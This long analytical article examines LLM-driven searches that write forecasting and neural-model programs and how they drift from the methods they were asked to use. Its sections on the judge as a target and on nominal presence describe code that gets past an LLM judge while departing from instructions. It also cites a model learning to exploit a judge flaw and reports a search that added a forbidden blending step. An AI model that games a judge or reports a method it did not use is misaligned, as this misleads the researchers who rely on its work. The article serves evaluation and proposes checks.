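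In an ensemble, adherence may even pay for itself. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that epidemic forecasters should build models whose errors are more independent. A simple case shows how much an ensemble gains from this. If $M$ equally accurate models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, and no tendency to be too high or too low, the RMSE of their average is

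$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Averaging ten models lowers the RMSE by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 26% if the correlation is 0.5. In the 2024–25 study, all four requests from AI co-scientist ended up as LightGBM models. If a judge had kept some of them as the networks and statistical models requested, each of those might have forecast a little worse, but an average of the four could still have been better.

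Martinson and colleagues describe the programs in their live ensemble as methodologically diverse. Knowing how diverse they were, and whether the judge contributed to that diversity, would help explain why the ensemble did well. One could test the judge's contribution by comparing ensembles with the same number of programs, built with and without the judge.

### The judge as a second target

When a judge's verdicts affect which program a search selects, even a small error rate can leave the search with the wrong method. Suppose a search produces 60 programs that depart from the requested method, and all of them forecast better than any faithful program. If the judge catches 95% of departures and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Under a veto, the search then selects the best departure the judge missed.

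This is an extreme case. Often some faithful program will be competitive. A judge's mistakes are also seldom independent, because it will probably treat similar programs alike. This makes it less likely that an unfaithful program will pass by chance, but it also means that a trick that works once will probably work again, and the search builds on programs that survived. For instance, a program might estimate a reproduction number in a well-documented function and then give the result almost no weight in the forecast. A judge that looks for the required components would find them all. Selection alone can favor such code, even if the language model doesn't intend to deceive.

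*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that repeated search against one validation set can overfit, and the same should hold for repeated search against one judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides direct evidence from a different setting, in which language models were trained with a judge's approval as the only reward. One test used a judge built with a known flaw that made it accept any answer lacking the usual box around the final result. The model began to exploit the flaw at training step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In another run against the same judge, however, the model wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

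A flaw in the judge therefore matters only if the model produces answers that trigger it. A forecasting program must also be accurate, so getting a departure from the requested method past the judge is useful only when the departure improves the forecasts. The documented departures fit this description, since language models readily write boosted trees, which often score well.

The danger also affects how to read the word "fidelity" in the paper's abstract. If the judge that selected the programs also rated the finished ones, higher ratings would be weak evidence, because the search had selected for them. A separate judge avoids the most obvious circularity. In *PersonalPlan* (2026), a study of AI-generated lesson plans for programming, the three language models that grade the final plans never contribute to the training reward, and the researchers first check the models against human raters.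 In a forecasting study, the final judge could be an epidemiologist who has seen neither the scores nor the first judge's verdicts. Another language model is cheaper but may miss the same errors as the first.

Another approach is to make the model that writes the code not responsible for accuracy. In *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026), an outer loop improves a written forecasting strategy, and a separate coding session turns the text into a program, with no mandate to replace the strategy with a better one. The prompt tells the coding model that it is "an ENGINEER, not a scientist" and that inaccuracy is never a defect. The model has six turns to use its tools and must stop as soon as the program runs without errors.

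This removes most of the pressure inside the coding session, but some can return through the outer loop. If that loop keeps strategies because their programs forecast well, it may keep one that the coding model implemented incorrectly. The coding model certifies its own implementation at the end of the session, so somebody else still has to compare the program with the text.

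## Simulated fish brain: accurate prediction with the wrong mechanism

A judge can compare a program with a written description of a method, but not with the process that generated the data. Nobody fully knows that process for an epidemic or an economy, but researchers know it for a simulation because it is written in code. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran ERA's kind of tree search on data from a simulated zebrafish larva. They measured separately how well the resulting programs predicted neural activity and how closely they matched the true circuit.

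### The circuit

The open-source simulator, simZFish, models the body of a 4 mm larva, the water around it, two eyes and a neural circuit based on findings from real fish. When the whole visual field moves, both real larvae and the simulated one turn and swim in the direction of the motion.

The programs have to predict 36 neural units in three layers:

- Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes and hold on to them for a while.
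- Twenty-four late units combine the signals from both eyes. They have no memory, so their activity depends only on what the early units are doing at that moment.
- Four command units control turning and swimming vigor, and change very slowly.

Leaving out an extra gate on four of the late units, the equations for the first two layers are

$$e_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,e_{t-1} + \alpha_t\, s_t, \qquad l_t = \sigma\big(\omega \odot (W e_t - b)\big)$$

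Here $e_t$ and $l_t$ are the activities of the early and late units at millisecond $t$, and $s_t$ is the visual drive. The matrix $W$ holds the connection strengths, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and $\omega$ and $b$ are gains and thresholds. The update rate $\alpha_t$ is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 while the fish swims, which helps the fish ignore visual motion caused by its own tail beats.

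### The prediction task

A program receives the activity at a given millisecond, the visual drive and a flag indicating whether the fish is swimming. It predicts the activity one millisecond later. The evaluator feeds each prediction back in, 256 times in a row, and computes the mean absolute error (MAE) over all units and steps. Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an MAE of 0.01 is 1% of the full range.

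The fish saw four stimuli: outward motion in both eyes, inward motion in both eyes, and two with inward motion in one eye and outward in the other. Lueckmann and colleagues split the recordings for three of the stimuli by time, with 70% for training, 10% for the search sample and 20% for an ordinary test. They kept the fourth stimulus out of the search.

They also checked whether the correct equations would score well. The true equations had almost no error when given the visual drive as input, but without it they did worse than a baseline that repeats the last observed activity. Activity in the true circuit stops when its input stops, whereas the recorded activity continued because the fish was still watching moving stripes. A search without the visual drive would therefore have chosen a program that predicts no change over the correct one.

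The same thing could happen in epidemic forecasting. ERA's COVID-19 programs had only past admissions and state populations as inputs, so a mechanistic program may have scored lower because it lacked data on factors such as immunity, rather than because its mechanism was wrong.

### Nearly perfect until the stimulus changes

In each search, Gemini 3 Flash could write up to 500 programs, and each program could run for up to 12 hours. The first search had no information about the circuit. Its prompt warned that the test would include new visual patterns and that the model "must capture the underlying causal rules, not memorize training sequences." But the score came only from the three familiar stimuli, so nothing in the selection enforced this instruction.

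On the ordinary test, the winner of this search beat standard forecasting networks by almost a factor of ten. A second search, which had information about the circuit's structure, found an even more accurate program. The table compares the two winners and the medians of the 50 best-scoring programs from each search. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Unconstrained winner | Structured winner | Unconstrained top 50 | Structured top 50 |
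|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| MAE, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse error, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On familiar stimuli, both winners are so accurate that the difference hardly matters. On the new stimulus, the unconstrained winner is off by 14% of the full range, about 2,800 times its error on the ordinary test. The ordinary test did not reveal this failure, even though it was a proper holdout with data from later in the recordings.

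The unconstrained winner was also an unusually bad choice from its group. Its error on the new stimulus is 17 times the median for the top 50 unconstrained programs, and at least three quarters of them did better. One search is too little to show that the very best scorers generally transfer worse. Picking a different program from the group would not have solved the problem, because even the group's lower-quartile error, 0.0064, is about 20 times the structured median.

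The winner's code would have reassured a casual reader. A comment next to one optimizer setting explains that the setting is for robustness to unfamiliar data.

### What a shortcut is in this circuit

Lueckmann and colleagues use "statistical shortcut" for a pattern that holds in the familiar stimuli but is not part of the circuit. They don't trace the exact patterns that the winner relied on, but a simplified case shows how one can arise. Suppose a neuron responds to inward motion in the left eye, whatever the right eye sees, and a program has learned that the neuron responds when both eyes see inward motion:

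| Left eye | Right eye | Neuron | Program's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Outward | Silent | Silent |
| Inward | Inward | Active | Active |
| Outward | Inward | Silent | Silent |
| Inward | Outward (new) | Active | Silent |

The program is right on all three familiar stimuli, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two rules make different predictions only for the fourth combination.

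Because the time steps are short, a program can also predict a late unit quite well from that unit's own last value, although the true late units have no memory. At rest, an early unit moves only 1% of the way toward its target in a millisecond, so the late units it drives usually change little too. The unconstrained winner's code makes this shortcut easy because it updates all 36 units with one rule that blends each unit's previous value with a new target. At the start of training, about 95% of the previous value carries over.

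Poor results on a new stimulus show that something is wrong, but not what. To find out, Lueckmann and colleagues intervened on the models. Their connectivity test nudges unit $j$ and measures how much the model's next prediction for unit $i$ changes:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_{t+1,i}}{\partial a_{t,j}}$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the activity of unit $j$ at time $t$. They averaged this over 11 starting states, from all units at 0 to all units at 1, without visual drive. The connectivity error in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences from the true circuit. In the true matrix, the late units depend on the early units and not on each other. The unconstrained winner largely missed the connections from early to late units and had the late units drive themselves and one another.

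A model that copied each late unit's last value but got everything else right would have 24 entries of 1 where the truth has 0, for an error of $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$. The middle half of the unconstrained top 50 have errors between 7.55 and 7.73, so most of these programs probably made much the same mistake. Their errors on the new stimulus vary far more proportionally, with the middle half between 0.006 and 0.023. Lueckmann and colleagues propose low error on a new stimulus as a strong sign of the right mechanism, but within this group it is a poor guide to which programs have better connections.

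The impulse test runs the model for longer. It switches on one unit or all of them, then tracks the activity for 256 steps without visual drive, once with the fish at rest and once with it swimming. Activity in the true circuit decays smoothly, at a rate that depends on whether the fish is swimming, while activity in the unconstrained winner oscillates.

Both interventions put the models into states that the fish probably never enters, such as all 36 units fully active. A model could fail there and still use roughly the right connections during normal behavior. The failure on the new stimulus makes that explanation less convincing, since the circuit's normal function is to respond to moving stripes.

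### Supplying the wiring diagram

For the second search, Lueckmann and colleagues added to the prompt a description of the circuit and a 24-by-8 table showing which early units connect to which late units. The entries are only true or false, so the search still had to find the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits.

The structured winner's pattern of excitation and inhibition between early and late units matches the true one in sign and relative strength, which is the most impressive result in the study. The rest of the improvement in connectivity is less surprising, because the prompt had already ruled out connections among the late units.

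Besides the wiring diagram, the prompt explained that the swimming flag changes how the early units update, that each early unit has its own visual input, and that late units do not depend on their own past. An anatomical map can show that two neurons don't connect, but not whether a neuron's activity persists after its input stops. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that a static wiring diagram can provide enough structure to recover mechanisms, but they tested the diagram together with these hints. Separate searches with only the diagram, only the hints, or a scrambled diagram would show which information helped recover the mechanism.

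The winning program has the right connections between the first two layers, and its activity decays much as it should, but its equations differ from the true circuit's. In the true circuit, most late units take a single weighted sum of their inputs, while the program gives each late unit a small neural network with 32 intermediate values. For the command units, the program uses a general-purpose network that takes all 24 late units as input. The connectivity test is probably not very sensitive to mistakes in the command units, since the true ones move only 0.05% of the way toward their targets in one step.

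In the supplement to the ERA paper, Aygün and colleagues describe the result more boldly, writing that the wiring diagrams allowed the algorithm to "autonomously discover the true, underlying mechanisms" of the circuit. According to the peer review file, a referee had objected that most of ERA's benchmarks tested prediction and not scientific discovery, and Aygün and colleagues cited the fish study in their reply. "Autonomously" is too strong for a search that started with the circuit's layout, but finding the signs and strengths of the connections from activity alone is still an achievement.

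This search probably used the table as instructed, when others in similar loops did not follow their instructions, because the structure was correct and using it improved the score. The structured winner's error on familiar stimuli is a fifth of the unconstrained winner's. The rules prohibited editing the table, but a program could have ignored it. A requested method that is merely plausible, like most of those in the COVID-19 study, has no such advantage.

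### Jaxley and the real fish

ERA has also written programs to forecast neural activity recorded from a real larva. The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) contains two hours of activity from 71,721 neurons, and programs forecast 32 time steps from the previous four. ERA's best general program was a neural network that beat every published baseline except when forecasting one step ahead. Aygün and colleagues wanted more interpretable models with some biophysics, so in an exploratory run they told ERA to use Jaxley.

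Jaxley simulates neurons from the physics of their membranes. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) designed it so that gradient descent can fit the properties of ion channels and synapses to recordings. They demonstrate it on a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with a million synapses.

ERA's program uses Jaxley to simulate each neuron separately, not to simulate the network. The simulations use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels change a cell's voltage. A learned component adjusts each neuron's biophysical parameters according to its recent activity. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then expands it again, takes the output of all the simulations and computes a correction for the whole brain. This correction is the program's only representation of interactions between neurons. The program was about as accurate as the standard time-series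 methods and less accurate than the best video-based model.

The program uses Jaxley, as requested, but only partly serves the purpose of the request. It uses an ordinary neural network for interactions, which are central to how a brain works. On the scale that the team used for the COVID-19 programs, "Partially Follow" seems about right.

There are good excuses for not implementing the requested method. No wiring diagram of this fish was available, and the recording has 36 times as many neurons as Deistler and colleagues' network. Detailed membrane physics could hardly have improved the score either, because ZAPBench has one measurement about every 0.9 seconds, whereas Deistler and colleagues simulated their network in steps of 0.025 milliseconds, or roughly 37,000 steps per measurement. Aygün and colleagues disclose the design and call it a reasonable hybrid.

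They also write that the correction effectively models a functional connectome, a map of which neurons influence which. The simulated fish gives a reason to doubt this, because a program with learned interactions predicted familiar data almost perfectly there but had the wrong connections. Even the simulated neurons may contribute little, since a component that resets their parameters from recent activity could be doing most of the forecasting. Removing the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and then the autoencoder, would show how much each contributes, but Aygün and colleagues report no such comparison.

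It may become possible to check the connections themselves, because Google Research (2025) and its partners at HHMI Janelia and Harvard were mapping the wiring of the same animal whose activity they had recorded.

### How much of this carries over

A simulated brain is about the easiest place to recover a mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues had data from all 36 units, with 400,000 samples at one-millisecond resolution and no measurement noise. The programs received the visual drive after retinal processing, so for the early units they had to learn little more than two update rates. The swimming flag removed the only random element, the timing of swims.

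Real recordings are noisy and leave out many influences, such as smells and sounds. For such data, Lueckmann and colleagues suggest giving the programs the recorded activity of sensory neurons and having them predict the activity of neurons further along. They also recommend ranking models mainly by their results on new stimuli or after interventions. Neuroscientists can often run both kinds of test, but epidemiologists cannot repeat a flu season under different conditions.

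Constraining the structure is even harder outside neuroscience. An epidemiologist can specify a renewal equation but has no reliable table of who infects whom. For economic growth, it isn't clear what the rows and columns of such a table would be. Most forecasters could supply only a rough and partly mistaken structure, and Lueckmann and colleagues did not test the search with one.

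## Why searches leave the requested method, and when it matters

The search that received the fish's wiring diagram was rewarded for using it, because the correct connections improved the score. Most requested methods do not improve the score in this way. The published cases suggest five explanations for why a search then leaves the method, some much better supported than others.

Two earlier problems arose instead from faults in the tests. Google Retrospective gained much of its lead from revised data, as Bracher and Funk found, and FluZoo's winner lost its lead after longer fitting. Such faults can make a program look better than it is even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

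### Four kinds of departure

An omission leaves out part of the requested method. In Shin's third run, for instance, the later peLASSO programs dropped the second penalty. A substitution replaces part of the method with something else, as when LightGBM models replaced the four core models in MAPS. The program for STGNN-AgACI omits the adaptive intervals and substitutes boosted trees for the requested graph network.

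A search can keep the requested method but add something to it. The description of CMU-climate_baseline specifies only quantiles of past years' admissions. Aygün and colleagues say ERA's version also has a "smoothing factor" that pulls the forecasts toward zero, but they don't report how strong the pull was or how much it changed the score. The pull would help whenever admissions run below past years' levels.

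The last kind is nominal presence, where a component runs but hardly affects the forecast. Suppose a program computes a forecast of 130 from a renewal equation and 100 from boosted trees, then gives the renewal equation a weight of 1%, for a combined forecast of 100.3. The code contains every part of the requested method, but removing the renewal equation would change the forecast by only 0.3. None of the studies confirms a case of nominal presence. The Jaxley neurons and the invented wastewater data are possible cases, because nobody has published how those forecasts change without them.

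### Many methods, nearly the same score

If two programs return identical forecasts, no accuracy score can separate them. More often the forecasts differ somewhat and the scores come out nearly equal. Machine learning researchers call the programs within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best score the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime:

$$\{f : S(f) \le S_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

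$S(f)$ is the score of program $f$, with lower being better, and $S_{\min}$ is the best score any program reaches. Predictive multiplicity means that programs with $S(f)$ close to $S_{\min}$ disagree about individual cases. Underspecification is the related problem that the data and the score don't determine which of these programs the search returns, even though the programs may behave very differently in use.

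Among the intermediate programs Shin reports, Run 2a ranks forecasters by past errors and contains no LASSO, while Runs 3a and 3b use adaptive LASSO. Their RMSEs on the search sample are 1.308, 1.309 and 1.307, so the score gives no reason to prefer the requested approach. In the later years, excluding 2020, their errors relative to the simple average are 0.976, 1.106 and 1.140. With 32 quarters, that is weak evidence about which method is better, but the programs clearly aren't interchangeable.

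Underspecification can also occur inside a single method. In the simplest epidemic model, people become infected at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-\gamma$. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day therefore fit the early weeks as well as 0.6 and 0.4 do, because both pairs give growth of 0.2 per day. But the share of people infected at the peak is

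$$1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}, \qquad R_0=\frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

which is 30% for the first pair and 6% for the second. A search that scores only the early weeks can't choose between them.

The simulated fish provides the most direct evidence, since its true circuit is known. The best unconstrained programs predicted familiar activity almost perfectly but had the wrong connections. Lueckmann and colleagues also cite earlier work on artificial neural networks, which found that similar predictions do not imply similar mechanisms.

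Searches seem to leave the requested method in the first place partly because they tend toward certain kinds of solutions. Aygün and colleagues ran separate searches on 92 forecasting data sets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark without requesting a method. The solutions converged strongly on gradient boosting and on models that combine forecasts or split a series into components.

Their genomics task, which is to remove technical differences between batches of single-cell data, is even more suggestive. One of the three runs asked to implement LIGER departed from the method's description and ended with ComBat, an older correction method, followed by a standard compression step. One of the three runs given no method ended with the same combination, which suggests that the request had stopped influencing the LIGER run. The other two LIGER runs followed the description, so chance in the search also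 affects the outcome.

### Small edits that add up

A search loop compares each new program with the best one so far, never with the original request. Small changes can therefore add up to a different method even if none of them looks like a violation. If every accepted edit preserved 95% of what remained of the requested method, about 10% would be left after 45 edits.

Shin's log shows this process for peLASSO. In the third run, the language model made 45 accepted changes to the starting script, and the RMSE fell from 1.504 to 1.216, an average of 0.006 percentage points per change. The forbidden blend entered this way at experiment 138. It added egalitarian ridge regression, which was already familiar because peLASSO can use it in the second step. But the blend applied it to all 23 forecasters and mixed the output into the result, which made it a second method.

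The way the loop restarts probably makes drift easier. Whenever the language model reached the limit of the text it could handle at once, a script opened a new session. There, the model read the instructions, the log and the code history, then continued from the program with the best score. That program might already have drifted from the requested method, and nothing required the model to restore the parts that earlier sessions had removed.

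A search can leave the requested method in a single step. The search that produced the best genomics program added ComBat in one change, at attempt 429 of 500. For the AI co-scientist programs, the published table of verdicts describes only the final code, so it doesn't show whether the search for STGNN-AgACI discarded a working graph network after hundreds of attempts or never produced one.

### Crashes and slow programs

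A complicated method has more ways to fail. If a program needs five parts and the language model gets each one right 80% of the time, all five work in 33% of attempts, compared with 80% for a simple program with one such part. The search can build only on programs that return a score, so the simple program has an early advantage even if the complicated one would forecast better once it worked.

This explanation for the missing graph network is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Aygün and colleagues replaced missing admissions with zeros so that the search could find programs that ran. They also ran the COVID-19 programs on ordinary processors, which train neural networks much more slowly than the graphics processors they used for several other tasks. However, ERA wrote a diffusion model and an ensemble of neural networks for other COVID-19 requests. Aygün and colleagues report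 no crash counts for these searches, so nobody outside the team can tell how often a graph network failed.

The log largely rules out this explanation for peLASSO. Only eight of Shin's 661 experiments crashed or ran out of time. The model could fix trivial bugs before logging a result, so the true number of failed attempts may be higher. But the early program that chose both penalties, as requested, ran without trouble and lost because its forecasts were poor.

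The need to limit computation is a better explanation for the Jaxley program. Aygün and colleagues write that its autoencoder accounts for interactions between neurons without the computation required to simulate synapses directly. Programs for that benchmark already took more than three hours each on average. However, the researchers don't report that ERA tried a connected network and that it ran too slowly.

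### Vague requests and missing data

Missing data caused some departures. ERA had no real wastewater measurements, so it wrote code that imitated requests for them. It is less clear that missing data explains the departure in STGNN-AgACI. A graph of states needs some measure of how strongly they are connected, and the search had only admissions and populations. But another COVID-19 program, CSTGT, used a simplified graph under the same restriction.

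A loose description often makes departures from a method harder to identify. Almost any code that uses gradient boosting satisfies a request for gradient boosting with sensible features. The genomics method Harmony includes a penalty that encourages cells from different batches to mix. ERA used an entropy-based penalty in one run and a linear one in the other two, and Aygün and colleagues accepted all three.

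The fish experiment comes closest to a controlled test of how a vague description affects a search. Only the second search received details of the circuit, and its programs came much closer to the true circuit. But those details also improved the score, so a precise description of a method that forecasts poorly might do less to keep a search on that method.

### Conflicting instructions

The layout of Shin's contract may have worsened the conflict between its ban on other methods and its later call for more radical approaches. The ban appears under the goal heading, not in the section headed "The rules", which covers the editable file, future data, packages, running time and random seeds. Under the contract, the model must also decide for itself which strategies to explore.

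Shin ran all three searches with the same text, so the effect of the conflict is plausible but untested.

The instructions in ERA's COVID-19 prompt are in milder tension. The prompt calls for a particular method and a function that will "generalize well," and it forbids cross-validation inside the function. Adaptive conformal inference uses errors from weeks the forecasting model was not fitted to, so a language model might interpret the ban as covering it. But this would be a weak explanation for the missing interval stage, because other COVID-19 programs include a conformal step.

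### The cases compared

In the table, "shown" means the published evidence establishes the mechanism in that case. For the first mechanism, it means only that the score allowed the departure. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits the facts but nobody has tested it.

| Case | Score does not separate methods | Small edits add up | Crashes or slow programs | Vague request or missing data | Conflicting instructions |
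|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist programs | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Weak evidence |
| COVID-19 programs with invented inputs | Shown | No evidence | No evidence | Shown | No evidence |
| Tuning peLASSO | Shown | Shown | Largely ruled out | No evidence | Plausible |
| Simulated fish without the wiring diagram | Shown | No evidence | No evidence | Shown | No evidence |
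| Jaxley program | Shown | No evidence | Plausible | Plausible | No evidence |

None of these cases is evidence of deliberate deception. Deception would require the language model to recognize that it had departed from the requested method and try to mislead people about it. Selection by score can produce the same code without any such intention. In the peLASSO experiment, the model openly recorded the forbidden blending step in its log entry for experiment 138, which describes an ensemble of 80% peLASSO and 20% egalitarian ridge regression.

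### When accuracy is enough

A hospital that wants to know how many beds to staff next week has little reason to care whether the forecast came from a graph network or boosted trees. If a program keeps forecasting better than the alternatives, it succeeds for that purpose, and insisting on the requested method could leave patients worse off. By this standard, the live results of Martinson and colleagues are valuable whatever their programs contain.

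If people want only the forecast, a better forecast is a success whatever method produced it. Its accuracy must still be real, so revised data and outcomes that arrive too late matter even here. The method matters when people want something else from the program.

### Giving credit to a method

Researchers often compare methods to learn which one to develop next. Aygün and colleagues present this as a strength of ERA, writing that "it can search over externally-supplied research ideas." A good forecast with the wrong label misleads these researchers by giving credit to a method that didn't produce it. A poor forecast can likewise discredit a method that wasn't used. MAPS did worse than the hub ensemble, and someone might abandon its mixture of neural networks and Gaussian processes because of a result that came from LightGBM.

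Aygün and colleagues properly handled a departure from the named method in their best genomics program. The program is named after BBKNN and scored 14% higher than the best published method, but it applies ComBat first. They disclosed this in the main text, then tested both their program and the published BBKNN code with and without ComBat. ComBat was critical to the improvement in both, so a laboratory that installed ordinary BBKNN because of the headline score would have left out an essential step.

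### Answering what-if questions

Public health agencies also use scenario modeling to examine what could happen under different assumptions, such as a change in people's behavior or an earlier vaccine. CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* describes this modeling separately from the hub's forecasts.

In the earlier renewal-equation example, a reproduction number of 1.1 led to a forecast of 110 infections. To model a measure that cuts transmission by 20%, an analyst lowers the reproduction number to 0.88 and gets 88. If each round of infection follows the last at a fixed interval, the forecast for the fifth round is 161 infections without the measure and 53 with it.

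A boosted-tree program trained on past admissions might also forecast 110 admissions, but it has no reproduction number to lower. Changing its inputs would only show what it forecasts from a different history of admissions. ERA's hybrid of CEPH-Rtrend_covid and OHT_JHU-nbxd has the same limitation, because it replaces the reproduction number with differences and ratios of earlier admissions.

Following the requested method is not enough to predict a policy's effect either. The renewal equation calculates the consequences of a 20% cut, but it can't establish that closing schools would produce one. A method's name can also overstate what it does. CounterfactualSimulation, one of the Deep Research programs, applies random shocks to a median forecast. That can describe uncertainty, but it can't show the effect of a particular policy unless someone knows what shock the policy would cause.

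### Forecasting under changed conditions

A substitute that works in ordinary weeks may fail when a new variant appears or hospitals change how they report. Boosted trees, for example, give the same prediction for any input above the largest one in their training data. If last week's admissions never exceeded 1,000 during training, a program that uses only that count makes the same forecast for 2,000 admissions as for 1,000. Programmers can reduce the problem by predicting growth rates, but a renewal equation doesn't have this limit.

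In the simulated fish, the unconstrained winner was nearly perfect until the stimulus changed, which shows how bad such a failure can be. But the requested method is not always safer. The wiring diagram helped because it was right. An epidemic model with the wrong assumptions about immunity could do worse than boosted trees in a new wave. In the economic experiment, the program closest to the request did worse than the simple average on later data. Performance under changed conditions depends on whether the method captures something that stays the same, which the requested method may not do.

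### Adding diversity to an ensemble

Departures can also reduce what an ensemble gains from combining models. Squaring the earlier formula for the RMSE of an average gives the error variance for $n$ unbiased models, where $v$ is the error variance of each model and $r$ is the correlation between any two models' errors:

$$v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten models and $v=1$, the ensemble's variance is 0.28 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.82 at a correlation of 0.8. The first ensemble is as good as an average of 3.6 independent models, and the second is as good as an average of 1.2. Adding more models with a correlation of 0.8 barely helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.8.

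Ten requests that all produce boosted trees may add little to an ensemble, even if each program is excellent. The ten models with a correlation of 0.2 could each have an RMSE 71% higher than the similar models, and their average would still be as accurate as the average of the similar ones.

Errors from real epidemic models are unlikely to have a correlation as low as 0.2, because most of the models learn from the same data. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* measured an average error correlation of about 0.60 among a set of models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and 0.82 within three clusters of similar models. With ten models, the averaged forecast would have an error variance of 0.64 or 0.84, respectively, relative to a single model's. The more varied group could then match the accuracy of the other with an RMSE about 14% higher per model, which is a useful margin but far below 71%. Averaging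 also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

ERA's COVID-19 programs may be more alike than their method names would indicate. Aygün and colleagues mention LightGBM in their notes on 12 of the 50 programs with requests, but only five of those 12 requests involved UMass-gbqr, the hub's boosted-tree model. The 12 programs use different features and processing steps, so their errors may still differ. Unless we know how correlated those errors are, the number of method names on the chart is a poor guide to how much an ensemble would gain from combining the programs.

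## How evaluators can test whether code implements the method

A reviewer who wants to know whether a program implements the requested method can start with cheap checks and move on to costlier ones where doubts remain. The table lists six, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List required and forbidden components | Requests too vague to test | Every fault in the code |
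| Trace each component to the forecast | Missing parts and code that never affects the output | Parts that are present but wrong |
| Remove a component and score again | Parts with almost no effect, and additions that produce the gain | Mistakes in a part that has a large effect |
| Compare outputs with a trusted implementation | Wrong formulas | Departures that only show up on untested inputs |
| Run the program on simulated data with known parameters | Estimates that don't measure what their names suggest | Estimates that are right but unused |
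| Have experts rate the code without seeing its score | Substitutions that take judgment to recognize | Whatever the experts overlook |

### Listing and tracing components

The reviewer should write the list before opening the code, because it is tempting to list whatever the code contains. For example, the description that ERA received for UM-DeepOutbreak requires a network with recurrent units and self-attention, training that treats each region as a separate task, and intervals from adaptive conformal inference. It also rules out the use of spatial correlation.

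A reviewer using this list would look for the rule that changes the intervals after every hit or miss. ERA's version apparently lacks this rule. Aygün and colleagues would have shown that if they had given a separate verdict for each component.

To trace a component, the reviewer starts from the returned forecast and works backward through the code. A coverage tool records which lines run, so the reviewer can see which branches never do. Comments and function names are not evidence that a component affects the forecast. The reviewer can also change a component's output and see whether the forecast moves. In the earlier example of nominal presence, raising the renewal equation's output by 10% would move the combined forecast only from 100.3 to 100.4.

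### Removing a component

After removing a component, the reviewer should check whether the forecasts change before looking at the score. If the forecasts stay the same, the component does nothing. If they change but the average score doesn't, the component works but doesn't help, which is not a departure from the requested method. For example, adaptive conformal inference could easily show no benefit over three test dates even if it were implemented correctly.

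Removing an unrequested addition also shows whether it produced the gain. Shin removed the bias correction from Run 2 and found that it had supplied nearly all of the run's lead on the holdout. Another variant, Run 2b, omits both the bias correction and the search over window lengths, and replaces the median with a weighted average. Its holdout error was 0.980 times the simple average's, compared with 0.990 for the version that lacked only the bias correction. On the search sample, Run 2b did worse, at 0.898 against 0.869. The window search and the median therefore helped on the search sample, whose outcomes were available to the search, but apparently not on the holdout.

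Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If a program averages two nearly identical forecasts, deleting either one changes little, and a reviewer might conclude that neither matters. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by also removing such parts together.

### Comparing with a trusted implementation

If a reliable version of the method exists, the reviewer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, called differential testing, in a benchmark of 102 tasks from machine learning papers. In each task, a language model writes a function, class or module that a paper describes. The tests run its code and the official code with the same random seed and check that final or intermediate results match within a numerical tolerance. Comparing intermediate results is especially useful for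 forecasting code, because different methods can produce similar forecasts.

Models often failed these tests even though they had no accuracy score to improve. GPT-5 solved 29.4% of the tasks when the feedback was only the failure and the execution log, and 71.6% when it included the correct code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 10.8% and 70.6%. Most failures came from misreading the paper or lacking domain knowledge, not from syntax errors. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, some departures from the requested method in forecasting searches may have begun as misunderstandings that the score did not penalize.

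The benchmark's tests have to exercise at least 80% of the official code, but this rule doesn't cover the generated code, so an extra step there that runs only in unusual conditions could go unnoticed. The official code may also differ from its paper, and annotators record these differences in their comments. For methods that use random sampling, a faithful program in another language won't reproduce the same draws, so the reviewer has to compare distributions of results over many runs.

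### Simulating data with known parameters

A reviewer who simulates hospital admissions knows the true reproduction number behind them, which nobody knows for real admissions. Suppose infections grow by 30% a week. If each infection leads to the next after exactly one week, the reproduction number is 1.3. If the gap is two weeks, the same growth implies a reproduction number of 1.3², or 1.69.

A reviewer can run a program twice on the same simulated admissions, which grow 30% a week, lengthening only the time between infections for the second run. A real renewal model should raise its estimate of the reproduction number from about 1.3 to about 1.69. A program that just divides this week's admissions by last week's and calls the result a reproduction number returns 1.3 both times. The forecasts might not reveal the difference, because both programs could extend the 30% growth.

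This test needs access to the estimate, so researchers would have to require programs to return intermediate quantities like this one along with the forecasts. A program might still compute the estimate correctly but not use it in the forecast, so the reviewer should also change the estimate inside the program and check that the forecast changes.

### Three misses in a row

A reviewer can test the update rule of adaptive conformal inference directly. With the earlier target miss rate of 0.2 and step size of 0.05, three misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.20 to 0.16, then 0.12, then 0.08, so the intervals should widen.

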